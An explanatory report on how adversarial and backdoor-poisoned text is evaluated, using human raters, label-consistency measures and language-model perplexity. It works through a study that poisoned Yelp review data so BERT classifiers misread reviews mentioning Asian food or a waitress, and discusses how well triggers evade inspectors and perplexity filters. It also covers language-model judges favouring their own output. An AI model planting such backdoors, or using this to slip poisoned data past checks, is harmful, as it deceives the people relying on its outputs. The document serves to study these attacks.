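# Testing adversarial text for label preservation and naturalness: human raters and language-model perplexity

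## What the tests measure: class, naturalness and predictability

Adversarial text is text altered on purpose so that a model handles it wrongly. The model is usually a classifier, a program that sorts texts into fixed classes such as positive and negative reviews, hateful and harmless posts, or news topics. Researchers build programs that produce adversarial text to learn how easily classifiers fail. Their papers usually also claim that the altered text still belongs to its original class and still reads naturally. Both claims are about readers, so researchers can't test them by measuring the classifier's errors. Instead, they use human raters, perplexity (a score for how predictable a text is to a language model), and, more recently, large language models prompted to do the raters' job.

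Morris, Lifland and colleagues (2020), in *Reevaluating Adversarial Examples in Natural Language*, give an example from a set of film reviews. A program that swaps words for near-synonyms changed "Great character interaction" to "Gargantuan character interaction", and the classifier's label changed from positive to negative. An evaluator has to judge whether the altered review is still positive and whether it reads like something a person wrote. Morris and colleagues classify the example as text that would make a reader suspicious, rather than text whose meaning has changed. A rater could reasonably disagree and answer that the sentiment is no longer clear, because "gargantuan" only means very large.

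### Altered inputs and altered training data

The film review is an example of a test-time attack, in which the classifier is already trained and the attacker changes only its input text. In backdoor poisoning, the attacker plants altered examples in the training data, each carrying a trigger, which may be a word, a phrase, a style or a theme. The trained model then behaves normally on ordinary text but misclassifies any input that contains the trigger. *A Systematic Review of Poisoning Attacks Against Large Language Models* (Fendley, Staley and colleagues, 2025) makes the same distinction. It covers only attacks that interfere with a model's data or training procedure, and excludes attacks on models that are already trained.

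In both settings, the usual measure of the attacker's success is the attack success rate, the share of altered texts that the target model misclassifies as the attacker intended. Papers differ in which texts they count in the total. Morris and colleagues include every text that the program tried to alter, even those for which it found no working alteration, so their rate also depends on how often the search succeeds. None of these rates measures how readers judge the altered texts. A program that replaced "amazing" with "awful" would change the classifier's output almost every time, but the new output would be correct because the text's meaning would have changed too.

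### Two senses of keeping a label

The person who meets a poisoned example is likely to be someone checking a training set, who sees the text together with the label that the dataset records for it. "Keeping the label" can then mean two different things. Write h(x) for the class that readers give to a text x, x′ for the altered version, and y′ for the label recorded beside the altered version. Then:

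label preservation: h(x′) = h(x)

label consistency: h(x′) = y′

Suppose an attacker takes a positive restaurant review, adds a trigger and records the result as "negative". Readers still call the text positive, so the alteration has preserved its class. It is nonetheless a visibly wrong training example, because anyone who opens the file sees a contented customer filed among the complaints. The possible outcomes for a review that began as positive are these:

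| Readers call the altered text | Recorded label | Label preservation | Label consistency |
|---|---|---|---|
| positive | positive | holds | holds |
| positive | negative | holds | fails |
| negative | positive | fails | fails |
| negative | negative | fails | holds |

The two conditions are equivalent when the original label is correct and the attacker does not change it, which is probably why papers often do not distinguish between them.

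Poisoning is clean-label when the recorded labels match the content of the texts, and dirty-label otherwise. In *Strategic Sample Selection for Improved Clean-Label Backdoor Attacks in Text Classification*, Kirci and Gursoy (2025) give the example of a hateful tweet recorded as "no hate speech", which is visibly mislabelled on inspection, whereas a harmless tweet with that label is not. They explain that clean-label poisoning is harder to carry out because the content of a harmless tweet already accounts for its label, so the model is less likely to learn to connect the label with the trigger.

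*Backdoor Learning in Language Models and Vision-Language Models* (2026) calls poisoning "clean-label" if the attacker leaves the recorded label unchanged, whereas Fendley and colleagues require that a human labeller judge the label correct. If a clumsy rewrite turns a positive review into a negative one while the record still says "positive", the sample is clean-label under the first definition but dirty-label under the second. Only a test with readers can distinguish such a sample from one whose label is still correct. *Kallima* (2022) contains an early test of this kind. Participants labelled poisoned samples, and the evaluators computed a "label consistency rate", the share of recorded labels that the participants' answers confirmed. Samples whose labels the attacker had left unchanged scored much higher than relabelled ones.

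Such tests are not routine. Of the 65 poisoning papers that Fendley and colleagues reviewed, only 15 dealt with clean labels, and the usual practice was to keep the alteration small and assume that a reader's label would not change. To address this, the review proposes a count called "human label disagreement". As printed, its formula adds one for every label that matches the human label, so a high value means agreement, despite the name.

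Readers also disagree with dataset labels on unaltered text. Dyrmishi, Ghamizi and Cordy (2023), in *How do humans perceive adversarial text?*, asked people to label unaltered reviews as positive or negative, and 88.78% of the answers matched the dataset. In the human evaluation for *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* (2025), a study of poisoned film reviews, the label consistency of unaltered reviews was 0.929. A score of 90% for altered text might therefore reflect some damage from the alterations or none, and telling which requires the same raters' score for the originals.

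### Class and meaning

In *Elephant in the Room*, Xu, Zhong and colleagues (2020) explain why text needs checks that image researchers can mostly skip. In the standard image example, faint noise added to a photograph of a panda makes a classifier call it a gibbon. The altered photograph still shows a panda because it looks almost the same as the original. But adding "not" to a sentence can reverse its sentiment while leaving nearly all of the wording unchanged. Xu and colleagues scored similarity and fluency automatically, but they had human judges decide whether the label was preserved because they considered that decision inherently human.

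To preserve meaning, the altered text must say the same thing as the original, not just stay in the same class. In a 2020 experiment, a generative model rewrote a Yelp review about good wine and liquor as praise for a polite waitress. Fendley and colleagues reprint this example, in which the sentiment class stays the same but the meaning changes.

A change can also preserve a text's meaning but alter its correct class, though this takes an unusual task. Morris and colleagues imagine a classifier that separates Modern English from Early Modern English. Changing "why" to "wherefore" keeps the meaning of a passage but changes its correct class. Label consistency can also fail by itself, as when an attacker keeps the meaning of a positive review but labels it negative. An evaluator who reports only one of the three properties therefore can't infer the other two.

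### The parts of naturalness

Naturalness is the degree to which a text reads like ordinary human writing of its kind, so the standard varies with the kind of text. Morris and colleagues point out that a sentence could pass without notice in a kindergartner's homework but look suspicious in an academic paper. They alter Shakespeare's line "Shall I compare thee to a summer's day?" in several ways. "Shall I compares thee" is ungrammatical, but its meaning is still clear. "Am I gonna compare thee" is grammatical and means the same as the original, but a reader who knows the period will suspect tampering. Replacing "summer's day" with "winter's day" keeps the line fluent but changes its meaning.

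Dyrmishi and colleagues turn these intuitions into separate measurements. Grammaticality can mean whether an altered text contains errors or whether the alteration introduced them. The distinction is important for online reviews because reviewers make many mistakes themselves. Morris and colleagues prefer to use an automatic grammar checker, since grammar follows rules. Dyrmishi and colleagues compared such a checker with their human participants and concluded that it cannot replace them.

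Clarity is the reader's rating of how well the text gets a message across, made without seeing the original. The suspicion rate is the share of texts that readers believe a computer has altered. Readers suspect some unaltered texts too, and in a study by Dyrmishi and colleagues, participants suspected 21.43% of the unaltered reviews. Altered texts have to match that rate to count as natural.

Detection is the share of altered words that readers can identify. Dyrmishi and colleagues measured it with and without telling participants how many words had changed. Participants who did not know the number were asked to find the altered words only if they had already called the text computer-altered, so that result covers only suspected texts. Participants who knew the number could find some of the words by guessing. A reader who picks n words at random from a text of T words, n of which are altered,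 will find n/T of the altered words on average. Some texts in the study had up to 40% of their words changed, so random guessing would find up to 40% of the altered words in those texts on average.

### Rating designs

The simplest design shows a rater one text at a time. This is closest to how people normally read, with no original for comparison, and it suits questions about a text's class, its clarity and whether it seems suspicious. Dyrmishi and colleagues gave each participant five altered and five unaltered reviews in random order, and showed nobody two versions of the same review. Morris and colleagues showed raters a shuffled mix of real and altered reviews and asked which was which. With equal numbers of each, an accuracy of 50% means raters cannot tell them apart.

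Two groups of raters can have the same accuracy but very different suspicion rates. When half the texts in a set are altered, accuracy equals (1 + A − U) / 2, where A and U are the suspicion rates for altered and unaltered texts. Raters who suspect 70% of the altered texts and 50% of the unaltered ones are therefore 60% accurate, as are raters who suspect 20% of the altered texts and none of the unaltered ones. An attacker would much rather face the second group, which misses 80% of the altered texts, than the first, which misses 30%.

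Raters need to see the original and altered text side by side to answer some questions, above all whether the alteration preserved the meaning and whether it introduced new errors. The wording of these questions strongly influences the answers. Morris and colleagues warn against asking how "similar" two passages are, because raters tend to call sentences similar when they share most of their words, even if the meanings differ. They showed their own raters each pair with the differences highlighted and asked how far they agreed that the changes preserved the original meaning. Dyrmishi and colleagues put the pairs at the end of their questionnaire, after the single texts, because participants who have studied a few pairs know what sort of tampering to expect.

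In an odd-one-out test, raters know that exactly one text in a group is altered and must pick it. *Causal-Guided Detoxify Backdoor Attack of Open-Weight LoRA Models* (2025) used this format in a user study with 34 participants, who saw sets of four clean samples and one with a trigger and picked the one they thought least natural. Random guessing would be right one time in five. Because every participant must choose, the result does not depend on how trusting or wary they are.

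*The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* used a looser version of this test. Each page mixed ten poisoned and ten clean reviews, and raters marked those that stood out to them. The page also included some crude alterations that an attentive rater should catch, because a rater who marked nothing would make every trigger look invisible. The raters had already labelled and compared samples of the same kinds in earlier tasks, partly so that they would know what to look for. This made them more like trained inspectors than casual readers, so the test is hard for a poisoned review to pass.

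Careless raters are a risk in all of these designs, particularly when researchers recruit them online for a few cents per answer. Xu and colleagues gave each worker a ten-question quiz with known answers, required 80% to continue, and hid one more control question on every page of ten. Raters judged whether the altered text was a good paraphrase of the original, how natural it read, and whether its sentiment was positive, negative or impossible to tell. They saw the original only for the paraphrase question, and a separate batch of 50 unaltered texts provided the baseline for naturalness and sentiment.

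### Votes, scales and agreement

Most studies collect several answers for each text and combine them. For class labels, the common method is a majority vote, which *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* took over seven raters. Voting removes stray errors, but it also exaggerates the group's tendency. If each of seven raters independently has a 40% chance of flagging a text, the majority will flag it only about 29% of the time; if each has a 60% chance, the majority will flag it about 71% of the time. How well hidden a trigger looks can therefore depend on how the answers are counted. *The Ultimate Cookbook* computed its detection results both by individual votes and by majority.

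Researchers mostly measure meaning and naturalness on a rating scale and report the mean. Morris and colleagues used five points, from "strongly disagree" to "strongly agree", and proposed that an alteration preserves meaning if its mean score is at least 4, the point labelled "agree". A mean of 3 is ambiguous because it may come from ten raters who were all unsure, or from five who strongly agreed and five who strongly disagreed. Dyrmishi and colleagues used four points, with no neutral middle, so a 2.5 from their study is not equivalent to a 2.5 from a five-point study. They also compared groups with a test based on the rank order of the answers, because the steps from 1 to 2 and from 3 to 4 may differ in size.

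Agreement between raters shows whether the question had a stable answer, but raw percentages overstate it. If two raters each call 90% of texts positive, they will agree on 82% of the texts by chance alone. The statistic kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. In this example, an observed agreement of 91% gives a kappa of (0.91 − 0.82) / (1 − 0.82), or 0.5.

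Morris and colleagues don't report kappa, but they counted how many of the ten judges chose the most popular of the five options for each pair of texts. The average was 5.09, compared with about 3.8 if the judges had chosen at random. So the judges agreed to some extent on whether meaning was preserved, though on a typical pair about half of them chose something other than the most common answer.

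### Perplexity

Raters cost money and time, and perplexity costs almost nothing. A language model reads a text as a sequence of tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and assigns each token a probability given the tokens before it. The probability of the whole text is the product of these numbers. That product shrinks with every added token, so a long text always looks less probable than a short one. To remove most of this effect, one takes the logarithm of each token's probability, averages the logarithms, reverses the sign and exponentiates. For a text of T tokens:

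perplexity = exp( −(1/T) × [ln p₁ + ln p₂ + … + ln p_T] )

Here p₁ is the probability of the first token, p₂ the probability of the second given the first, and so on. Perplexity equals 1 divided by the geometric mean of these probabilities. A perplexity of 10 means that the model's predictions were, on average, as uncertain as a choice among ten equally likely tokens.

Suppose a text has four tokens with probabilities 0.2, 0.1, 0.5 and 0.01. Their product is 0.0001, and the fourth root of the product is 0.1. The perplexity is the reciprocal of that root, which is 10. If an attacker replaces the last token with one 100 times less likely, at 0.0001, the product falls to 0.000001 and the perplexity rises to 31.6.

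The same replacement in a longer text nearly disappears. Making one token k times less likely multiplies perplexity by k^(1/T), and with k = 100 and T = 40 the factor is 1.12, an increase of about 12%. The datasets of Xu and colleagues give an idea of real lengths. Their film reviews average 22 words and their longer Yelp reviews 82; if each word is one token, the same odd word adds about 23% to the perplexity of an average film review and 6% to that of an average long Yelp review. A human reader might spot it equally fast in both. (In practice an odd word often makes the words after it less predictable too, so the true increase can be larger than this calculation gives.)

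According to *A Survey on Backdoor Threats in Large Language Models (LLMs)* (2025), the field treats low perplexity as a sign of fluent, predictable text, while filters are more likely to flag samples with high perplexity. Predictability has no necessary connection with class or meaning. Tavakolian, Purmehdi and Baek (2026) illustrate this in *Rethinking Communication Metrics* with made-up but plausible values. A faithful paraphrase of the message "The weather is cold today" has a perplexity of 18, an unrelated sentence about a dog asleep on a sofa has 22, and a jumble of words from both has 120. The jumble is easy to identify by its perplexity, but the paraphrase and the unrelated sentence are hard to tell apart.

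### The model that does the scoring

A text's perplexity depends on the language model used to compute it. For altered text, evaluators want a clean language model, meaning one trained only on unaltered text. A model trained on many texts containing the trigger would assign the trigger a high probability, so the altered text could have low perplexity even if it was odd.

Even clean training data can make perplexity a poor measure of naturalness if it is the wrong kind of text. In *GenAug*, a study of machine-written review text, Feng, Gangal and colleagues (2020) started from GPT-2, a language model whose training data they describe as mainly newswire and discussion forums. For scoring, they trained it further on two million Yelp reviews. They note that text unlikely to appear on Yelp will typically get a higher perplexity from this model. That helps in testing whether a text passes for a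 Yelp review, but it is a drawback in testing whether the text is good English, because a well-written paragraph from a legal contract would score badly.

Perplexity differs greatly between datasets even before anyone alters the text. In *Large Language Models are Good Attackers* (2024), unaltered text averages a perplexity of 51.96 on AG News (news items), 295.63 on SST-2 (film reviews) and 660.3 on HSOL (tweets for detecting hate speech). News follows conventions that language models have seen very often, while tweets are short and full of slang, so the ratio between their scores does not measure how much more natural the news is. Formatting probably also affects the scores, since SST-2 stores its sentences with irregular capitals and spaces around the punctuation. *The Ultimate Cookbook for Invisible Poison* restored normal formatting before showing such reviews to raters, so a perplexity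 computed on the stored version would describe a slightly different text from the one they judged.

For these reasons many studies report the change in perplexity between original and altered text, measured with a single model. The size of that change is hard to interpret without the original text's perplexity. *Kallima* reports an average increase of 12.74 for one kind of poisoned text, which would be about 25% of a starting perplexity of 51.96 but about 2% of 660.3. Some researchers also correct the score itself for length or for the rarity of individual words, as Feng and colleagues do in the fluency measure they prefer to plain perplexity.

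## Restaurant reviews inscribed with a trigger, 2020

Chan, Tay and colleagues (2020), in *Poison Attacks against Text Datasets with Conditional Adversarially Regularized Autoencoder*, tested the same kinds of altered restaurant reviews with human raters, a classifier and a language model, and the results did not always agree. Readers almost always called the altered reviews positive, as intended, but found many of them unnatural. Yet one altered set had a lower perplexity than real reviews.

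### The reviews and the tests

The team wanted to bias a sentiment classifier so that it would label a positive review negative if the review mentioned Asian food or a waitress (their stand-in for women in general). Their generator, CARA, converts a review into a list of numbers, mixes in a second list that represents the theme, and generates a new review from the mixture. It has separate components for generating positive and negative reviews, and uses the one that matches the label in the dataset.

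Five people each rated 400 texts: 100 original reviews, 100 with the Asian theme, 100 with the waitress theme, and 100 real reviews with the words in each sentence shuffled. They judged whether each text was positive, whether it mentioned either theme and whether it was natural, and the team used the majority answer. To compute perplexity, the team trained a recurrent language model, an older design that processes text one word at a time, on unaltered Yelp reviews. The first four rows below are percentages of texts.

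| | Original | Asian-inscribed | Waitress-inscribed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged positive | 98 | 98 | 100 | 99 |
| Judged natural | 96 | 29 | 61 | 5 |
| Judged to mention "Asian" | 11 | 56 | 0 | 10 |
| Judged to mention "female" | 2 | 0 | 86 | 1 |
| Perplexity | 25.9 | 103.8 | 20.3 | 6127 |

As an automatic check on the labels, the team also trained a sentiment classifier, based on the language model BERT, on unaltered reviews. They then ran it on inscribed reviews at four trigger strengths. Strength 2, which gives the theme twice the weight of the original review in the mixture, was the default, so the raters presumably saw reviews of this strength. The figures are the percentage of texts that the classifier labelled correctly.

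| Trigger strength | Original text | 0.5 | 1 | 1.5 | 2 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Asian theme | 98.2 | 97.7 | 95.7 | 94.2 | 91.9 |
| Waitress theme | 98.2 | 96.7 | 94.8 | 95.6 | 95.6 |

### Shuffled reviews keep their class

Readers called 99% of the shuffled reviews positive and only 5% of them natural. To recognise a positive review, they only had to find a word like "great" or "delicious", and shuffling leaves those words in place. Shuffling also made little difference to the theme questions, where readers found a mention of "Asian" in 11% of the originals and 10% of the shuffled texts. A high score on label preservation is therefore no evidence that a text is coherent, since a generator that produced only jumbled words could score almost perfectly.

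Chan and colleagues did not report how their classifier handled the shuffled reviews, but Pham, Bui and colleagues (2020) ran a similar test on film reviews in *Out of Order*. They took sentences that BERT-type classifiers had labelled correctly, half of them positive and half negative, and shuffled the words. The classifiers still gave the right label 84% of the time, when guessing would give 50%, and their average confidence fell only from 0.99 to 0.96. Similar models trained to recognise ungrammatical sentences rejected most of the shuffled ones, so these models can register word order when the task requires it, which sentiment classification mostly doesn't. *Studying word order through iterative shuffling* offers further evidence.

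The system in that 2021 paper receives only the unordered words of a sentence, searches for a plausible order and then classifies the result. It reached 94% of the usual accuracy on the same film reviews.

Pham and colleagues argue that a system that understood language would refuse to classify a shuffled sentence if it had that option. Human raters had a similar option in *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* (2017), an earlier study of rewritten Yelp sentences. They could answer "positive", "negative" or "neither", which covered contradictory, neutral and nonsensical text. With that choice, raters would probably have marked some of the shuffled reviews "neither", and the label test would have partly measured coherence.

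### The classifier as a label check

For the Asian theme, the classifier's accuracy fell by 6.3 points from the originals to the texts with the strongest trigger, while the readers' stayed at 98%. The wording of some published examples may help explain the difference. Three of the 15 Asian-inscribed texts contain the lukewarm word "decent", and one of those also calls the food "pricey". Readers who have to choose between positive and negative may still call such a text positive.

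Two studies that rewrote Yelp sentences to reverse their sentiment found a gap in the other direction, with classifiers detecting the intended sentiment more often than human judges did, by about 8 to 20 percentage points. *Style Transfer from Non-Parallel Text by Cross-Alignment* tested two systems, which scored 83.5% and 78.4% by classifier and 70.8% and 62.6% by human judgement. *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders* (2017), which introduced the model that CARA extends, reported 81.8% and 77.1% by classifier and 74% and 57% by human judgement. In both studies, the judges could choose a neutral answer but the classifiers could not.

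The figures from the 2017 cross-alignment study are not directly comparable with those for CARA, because reversing a sentiment is harder than keeping it. But they show that a classifier with 97% accuracy on real sentences can be much less reliable on generated ones. The classifier and the generator have also learned from the same labelled reviews. If CARA's positive component has learned words typical of positive Yelp reviews, a classifier trained on Yelp will recognise them even in a sentence that makes little sense.

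The automatic check is more revealing on the study's other datasets, for which Chan and colleagues did not report human ratings. These datasets test natural language inference, the task of deciding whether a second sentence follows from a first, contradicts it or does neither. The team inscribed second sentences that followed from the first, and tried to make poisoned classifiers call them contradictions. On the SNLI dataset, the poisoned BERT classifier called 99.6% of the inscribed sentences contradictions, but a BERT classifier trained without poisoned data also did so for 54.5% of them.

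The published examples suggest that the unpoisoned classifier was often right. In one, the first sentence describes a woman in a blue shirt and green hat looking at the camera, and the inscribed sentence describes a woman posing for a picture of a man in a red shirt, so the second no longer follows from the first. If "contradiction" is now the correct answer for many of these pairs, the 99.6% overstates how often the attack caused an error. This problem is much smaller for the Asian-themed reviews, because the unpoisoned classifier called only about 8% of them negative.

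### The class stays, the content goes

Chan and colleagues published 15 pairs of original and inscribed reviews for each theme. In most pairs, the inscribed review keeps the original's sentiment but little else of its meaning. For example, a positive review of a haircut became "Our waitress was accommodating and the waitress was professional," and a positive review of flavourful shrimp fajitas became "Food is good Thai fare."

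This follows from how the generator works. It chooses a positive component because the review is labeled positive in the dataset, regardless of its text. The effect is clearest when the original expresses no opinion. "But slowly moved into the hot sandwich section" has no obvious sentiment, yet the inscribed version praises a terrific waitress and a pleasant crew. If a reader calls the original neutral and the new text positive, label preservation has failed for that pair. However, the new text matches the original's recorded label, so it is counted as a success in the study's total.

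Such originals probably exist because each sentence is given the label of its whole review. The 2017 cross-alignment study labeled its Yelp data this way, called doing so an oversimplification, and removed 37 of its 500 test sentences after judges found them neutral. Chan and colleagues' published originals are also mostly single sentences.

Some inscribed texts also fail in the other direction. One turned a remark that a restaurant had been around for a while and was consistent into "Waitress was really informative and not professional." Readers rated all 100 waitress-inscribed texts in their sample positive, so texts like this one were either rare in the sample or rated positive anyway.

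None of the reported measures compares an inscribed review with its original. A generator that answered every input with "Waitress was great!" would do well on all of them, because the sentence is positive, mentions a woman, reads naturally and is easy to predict. The cross-alignment study describes the same loophole in its own first evaluation, where a system could score well by always producing the same correct sentence. Its judges therefore also saw each source sentence beside the rewritten versions and compared their meanings. A similar comparison would have tested whether CARA preserves a review's meaning as well as its label.

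### Why the waitress reviews beat real reviews on perplexity

Perplexity and human readers both rank the waitress-inscribed reviews as more natural than the Asian-inscribed ones, and those as more natural than shuffled text. But perplexity misplaces the original reviews. The waitress-inscribed reviews have 22% lower perplexity than the originals, although readers found them natural 35 percentage points less often. Testing whether altered reviews would pass among real ones requires this comparison with the originals.

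Perplexity and the readers' ratings also differ in how far the Asian-inscribed reviews are from the originals. Perplexity multiplies as text becomes less predictable, so it makes sense to compare it on a logarithmic scale. On that scale, the Asian-inscribed reviews are about a quarter of the way from the originals to the shuffled texts, compared with almost three-quarters of the way on the readers' naturalness scale.

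Chan and colleagues suggest that some of the real reviews contain uncommon expressions, which are hard for the language model to predict. If nine-tenths of the words in the originals were as predictable as those in the waitress reviews, with a perplexity of 20.3, the remaining tenth would need a perplexity of about 230 to bring the total to 25.9. Names, slang and small mistakes could plausibly raise the perplexity that much, and the published originals include "Uncle George" and "Best Chinese food on town." Readers are used to such things in reviews and wouldn't necessarily rate a text lower because of them.

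That accounts for the originals' higher perplexity, but there may be a second cause, though this is an inference from the study's design and not one of its findings. The generator and the scoring model were both trained on Yelp reviews. A generator tends to produce word sequences that were common in its training data, and a scorer trained on the same data gives those sequences high probabilities. Stock phrases would then lower the perplexity whether or not the whole sentence sounded as if a person had written it.

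The published examples fit this explanation. Eleven of the 15 waitress-inscribed texts contain the words "waitress was", and six contain "attentive" or "professional". A model trained on Yelp can easily predict "was" after "waitress". Perplexity is also computed separately for each text, so repeating a phrase across texts does not raise it. But each rater read 100 waitress reviews among their 400 texts and may have begun to recognise the pattern, which would have lowered their naturalness ratings.

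Earlier experiments support part of this. In *Adversarially Regularized Autoencoders*, a language model trained on real sentences gave other real sentences a perplexity of 27.4, but sentences written by a second language model scored 18.8. Sharing a source was not enough by itself to lower perplexity, since sentences from the autoencoder that CARA builds on scored 44.3 in the same test.

Generated text can be more predictable than real text even when the generator and the scoring model are trained on different corpora. In *Eval all, trust a few, do wrong to none*, Cífka, Alfonseca and colleagues (2018) found this for some generators trained on news summaries, whose output they scored with a language model trained on a different news collection. They took it as a clear sign of mode collapse, in which a generator produces only a narrow range of typical outputs. For CARA, the shared corpus and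 a narrow range of phrases could both have made the output more predictable.

Shen, Mueller and colleagues (2019), in *Educating Text Autoencoders*, explain that ordinary perplexity cannot detect a generator that keeps repeating a few common sentences. They therefore also measured reverse perplexity by training a language model on the generated text and testing it on real text. Reverse perplexity is high if the generated text lacks variety. In the 2017 autoencoder experiment, the language model's sentences had a low ordinary perplexity of 18.8 but a reverse perplexity of 90.6, compared with 27.4 for a model trained on real text. Chan and colleagues reported only ordinary perplexity.

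Two further measurements would help to separate the explanations. One is the reverse perplexity of the waitress reviews, and the other is their ordinary perplexity under a model trained on reviews from another site. If their advantage over real reviews disappeared under that model, the shared corpus would be the likelier cause.

The closest outside test of perplexity as a measure of naturalness is in *Evaluating Style Transfer for Text* (2019). Mir, Felbo and colleagues trained a recurrent language model on Yelp sentences and used it to score rewrites from three generators, including CARA's parent model. Three people rated each text for naturalness, and sentence perplexity had no significant correlation with their ratings. This is compatible with the very high perplexity of Chan and colleagues' shuffled text, because a measure can identify scrambled text and still fail to rank sentences that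 are all more or less readable.

### Shared sources when a language model is the judge

A similar problem arises when large language models both write text and judge it. In *Preference Leakage*, Li, Sun and colleagues (2025) had three large models write answers to 30,000 prompts each, and trained smaller models on the answers. The large models then judged the smaller ones against each other. They measured this bias as the percentage by which a small model's win rate under the judge whose answers it was trained on exceeded its average win rate under the two judges being compared. If that judge picks the small model 62% of the time and the other judge picks it 38% of the time, the average is 50% and the excess is 24%. For GPT-4o and Gemini 1.5, the average excess was 23.6% with one type of small model and 27.9% with another. For GPT-4o and Llama 3.3, it was close to zero.

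Language models used as judges may favour their own output partly because it is more predictable to them. *Self-Preference Bias in LLM-as-a-Judge* (2024) found that most judge models favoured answers with lower perplexity, whether or not they had written them. However, *Self-Preference Bias in Rubric-Based Evaluation of Large Language Models* (2026) found that judges still favoured their own output among answers of similarly low perplexity. The effect was clear for programming tasks, with a ratio of 1.48 (1 means no favouritism), but tiny for health questions, at 1.03.

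*Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) found no significant self-preference after controlling for the quality of the material and the severity of each judge, at least when the judges did not know whose work it was. *The Judge Is Not Impartial* (2026), a study of medical answers, found self-preference in every judge it tested, and answer quality did not explain it. The cause of self-preference is unsettled, but an evaluator of inscribed text can avoid much of the risk by choosing a judge from a different model family than the generator.

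### How much the human ratings can support

Each set has only 100 texts, so the percentages are uncertain. The table gives 95% confidence intervals, calculated with the Wilson formula, which works well for percentages near 0 or 100.

| | Original | Asian-inscribed | Waitress-inscribed | Shuffled |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Judged positive | 93–99 | 93–99 | 96–100 | 95–100 |
| Judged natural | 90–98 | 21–39 | 51–70 | 2–11 |

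The differences in naturalness are far too large to be explained by sampling error. The gap between the originals and the waitress reviews is 35 points, with a confidence interval of roughly 25 to 45. Both the originals and the Asian-inscribed reviews scored 98% on the label test, but the counts are compatible with a true loss of about five points. The human test could therefore barely confirm or rule out the six-point fall measured with the classifier.

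These intervals account for the choice of texts but not the choice of raters. The same five people rated everything, and another five might have been stricter about what is natural. The majority vote also affects the size of the gap. If every text in a set had the same chance of seeming natural to any one rater, majority figures of 96% and 61% would correspond to individual figures of about 83% and 56%, a gap of 27 points instead of 35. Real texts vary, so the gap for individual raters probably lies between the two.

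A more serious weakness is that the rated sample seems to have contained few or no negative reviews. Chan and colleagues describe the inscribed reviews as originally positive, and readers called 98% of the originals positive, which would be very unlikely in a sample drawn from both classes. The raters may well have read carefully, but we can't tell from the label figures, because if there were no negative reviews, a rater who answered "positive" every time would have scored 100% on all four sets.

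The number of neutral sentences gives some reason to doubt the ratings. If neutral sentences were as common as in the 2017 cross-alignment study, about seven of the 100 originals would be neutral, but a majority of raters called all but two positive. The two datasets may differ, or the raters may have had no neutral option. Adding negative reviews, with and without a trigger, would have shown whether raters tended to answer "positive" regardless of the text.

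The study also lacks a control between the originals and the shuffled text. Almost any grammatical sentence will seem more natural than random words, so scoring above the shuffled reviews shows little. Reviews that CARA had rewritten without adding a theme would be a better comparison. If readers found those unnatural too, some of the loss would come from the generator rather than the trigger. The classifier's results suggest this for the waitress theme, where accuracy dropped at the weakest setting and changed little at stronger ones.

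Chan and colleagues attribute the difference between the two themes to the amount of training data, since 1,522 training samples contained "waitress" and only 420 contained "Asian". That is plausible, but two themes are too few to test it, and they also differ in other ways. A mention of a waitress fits easily into a short sentence about good service, whereas the Asian theme often produced strings of cuisines, such as "Great Korean Asian Chinese meat that is decent."

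### Positive reviews filed as negative

The raters judged only the text of the reviews, not the labels that such reviews carry in the poisoned training set, where the team labeled inscribed positive reviews as negative. This is dirty-label poisoning. If readers judged the training reviews as they judged the test samples, they would agree with about 2% of the recorded labels for the Asian theme and none for the waitress theme.

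The high label scores therefore suggest that the trained classifier is usually wrong when it calls an inscribed review negative, but they also mean that a person reading a poisoned training review could see that its label is wrong. That person would first have to find one, and the attack worked with about 1% of the training samples poisoned. Readers also dispute some labels in ordinary datasets, so a few more mistakes might not raise the total noticeably. But a checker who sorted the disputed reviews by subject could notice how many of them praised a waitress.

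## Readers' judgements of word-substitution attacks

CARA generated whole new reviews, but most programs that attack trained classifiers only swap a few words for near-synonyms until the classifier's answer changes. According to a list that Dyrmishi and colleagues compiled, most of the papers that introduced these attacks used fewer than ten raters, or none, to check whether the altered text kept its class and still read naturally. Larger and more careful surveys have since given much less favourable results.

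### Stricter questions and stricter attacks

In 2020 Morris and colleagues proposed that an altered text should count as a success only if it fools the classifier and meets whichever of four constraints the situation calls for: keeping the original's meaning, adding no grammatical errors, sharing most of its characters with the original, and arousing no suspicion. A program can measure the overlap in characters, so they tested the other three constraints on texts from two attacks, TextFooler and GeneticAttack. TextFooler replaces words in order of how much each one matters to the classifier. GeneticAttack uses a genetic algorithm, which evolves many altered versions at once.

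Ten online workers rated from 1 to 5 how well each altered text preserved the original meaning. TextFooler averaged 3.28 and GeneticAttack 2.70, both below the proposed threshold of 4. In a separate test on film reviews, workers suspected that 57% of TextFooler's texts and 18.6% of the originals had been altered.

*Is BERT Really Robust?* (2019), the paper that introduced TextFooler, had reported much better results. Its judges rated each altered text as similar to the original (1 point), ambiguous (0.5) or dissimilar (0), and film reviews scored 0.91. Morris and colleagues' raters gave TextFooler's film reviews 3.37 out of 5, which is 0.59 on a scale from 0 ("strongly disagree") to 1 ("strongly agree"). The two studies attacked different classifiers, so the texts differed, but much of the gap probably comes from asking judges whether texts were "similar", a word Morris and colleagues warn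 against using.

Hauser, Meng and colleagues (2021), in *BERT is Robust! A Case Against Synonym-Based Adversarial Examples in Text Classification*, also suspected that workers comparing two long documents that differ in only a few words may not bother with the details. Their own raters saw only an 11-word window around each swap, with the changed word highlighted, and gave TextFooler 3.47 out of 7, equivalent to 0.41 on a 0-to-1 scale.

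Morris and colleagues then made TextFooler stricter. The program represents each word as a list of numbers, with similar lists for synonyms, and compares words by the cosine similarity of their lists, which is highest, at 1, when the lists point in the same direction. TextFooler had accepted replacements with a similarity as low as 0.5. The team raised this threshold to 0.9 based on people's answers about pairs of words. They also required a similarity of 0.98 between whole sentences and rejected any change that made LanguageTool, an automatic grammar checker, report a new error.

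| | IMDb | Yelp | Rotten Tomatoes | SNLI | MNLI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Meaning rating, original settings | 3.41 | 3.05 | 3.37 | – | – |
| Meaning rating, stricter settings | 4.06 | 3.94 | 4.18 | – | – |
| Attack success, original settings (%) | 85.0 | 93.2 | 86.6 | 94.5 | 95.1 |
| Attack success, stricter settings (%) | 13.9 | 5.3 | 10.6 | 7.2 | 14.8 |

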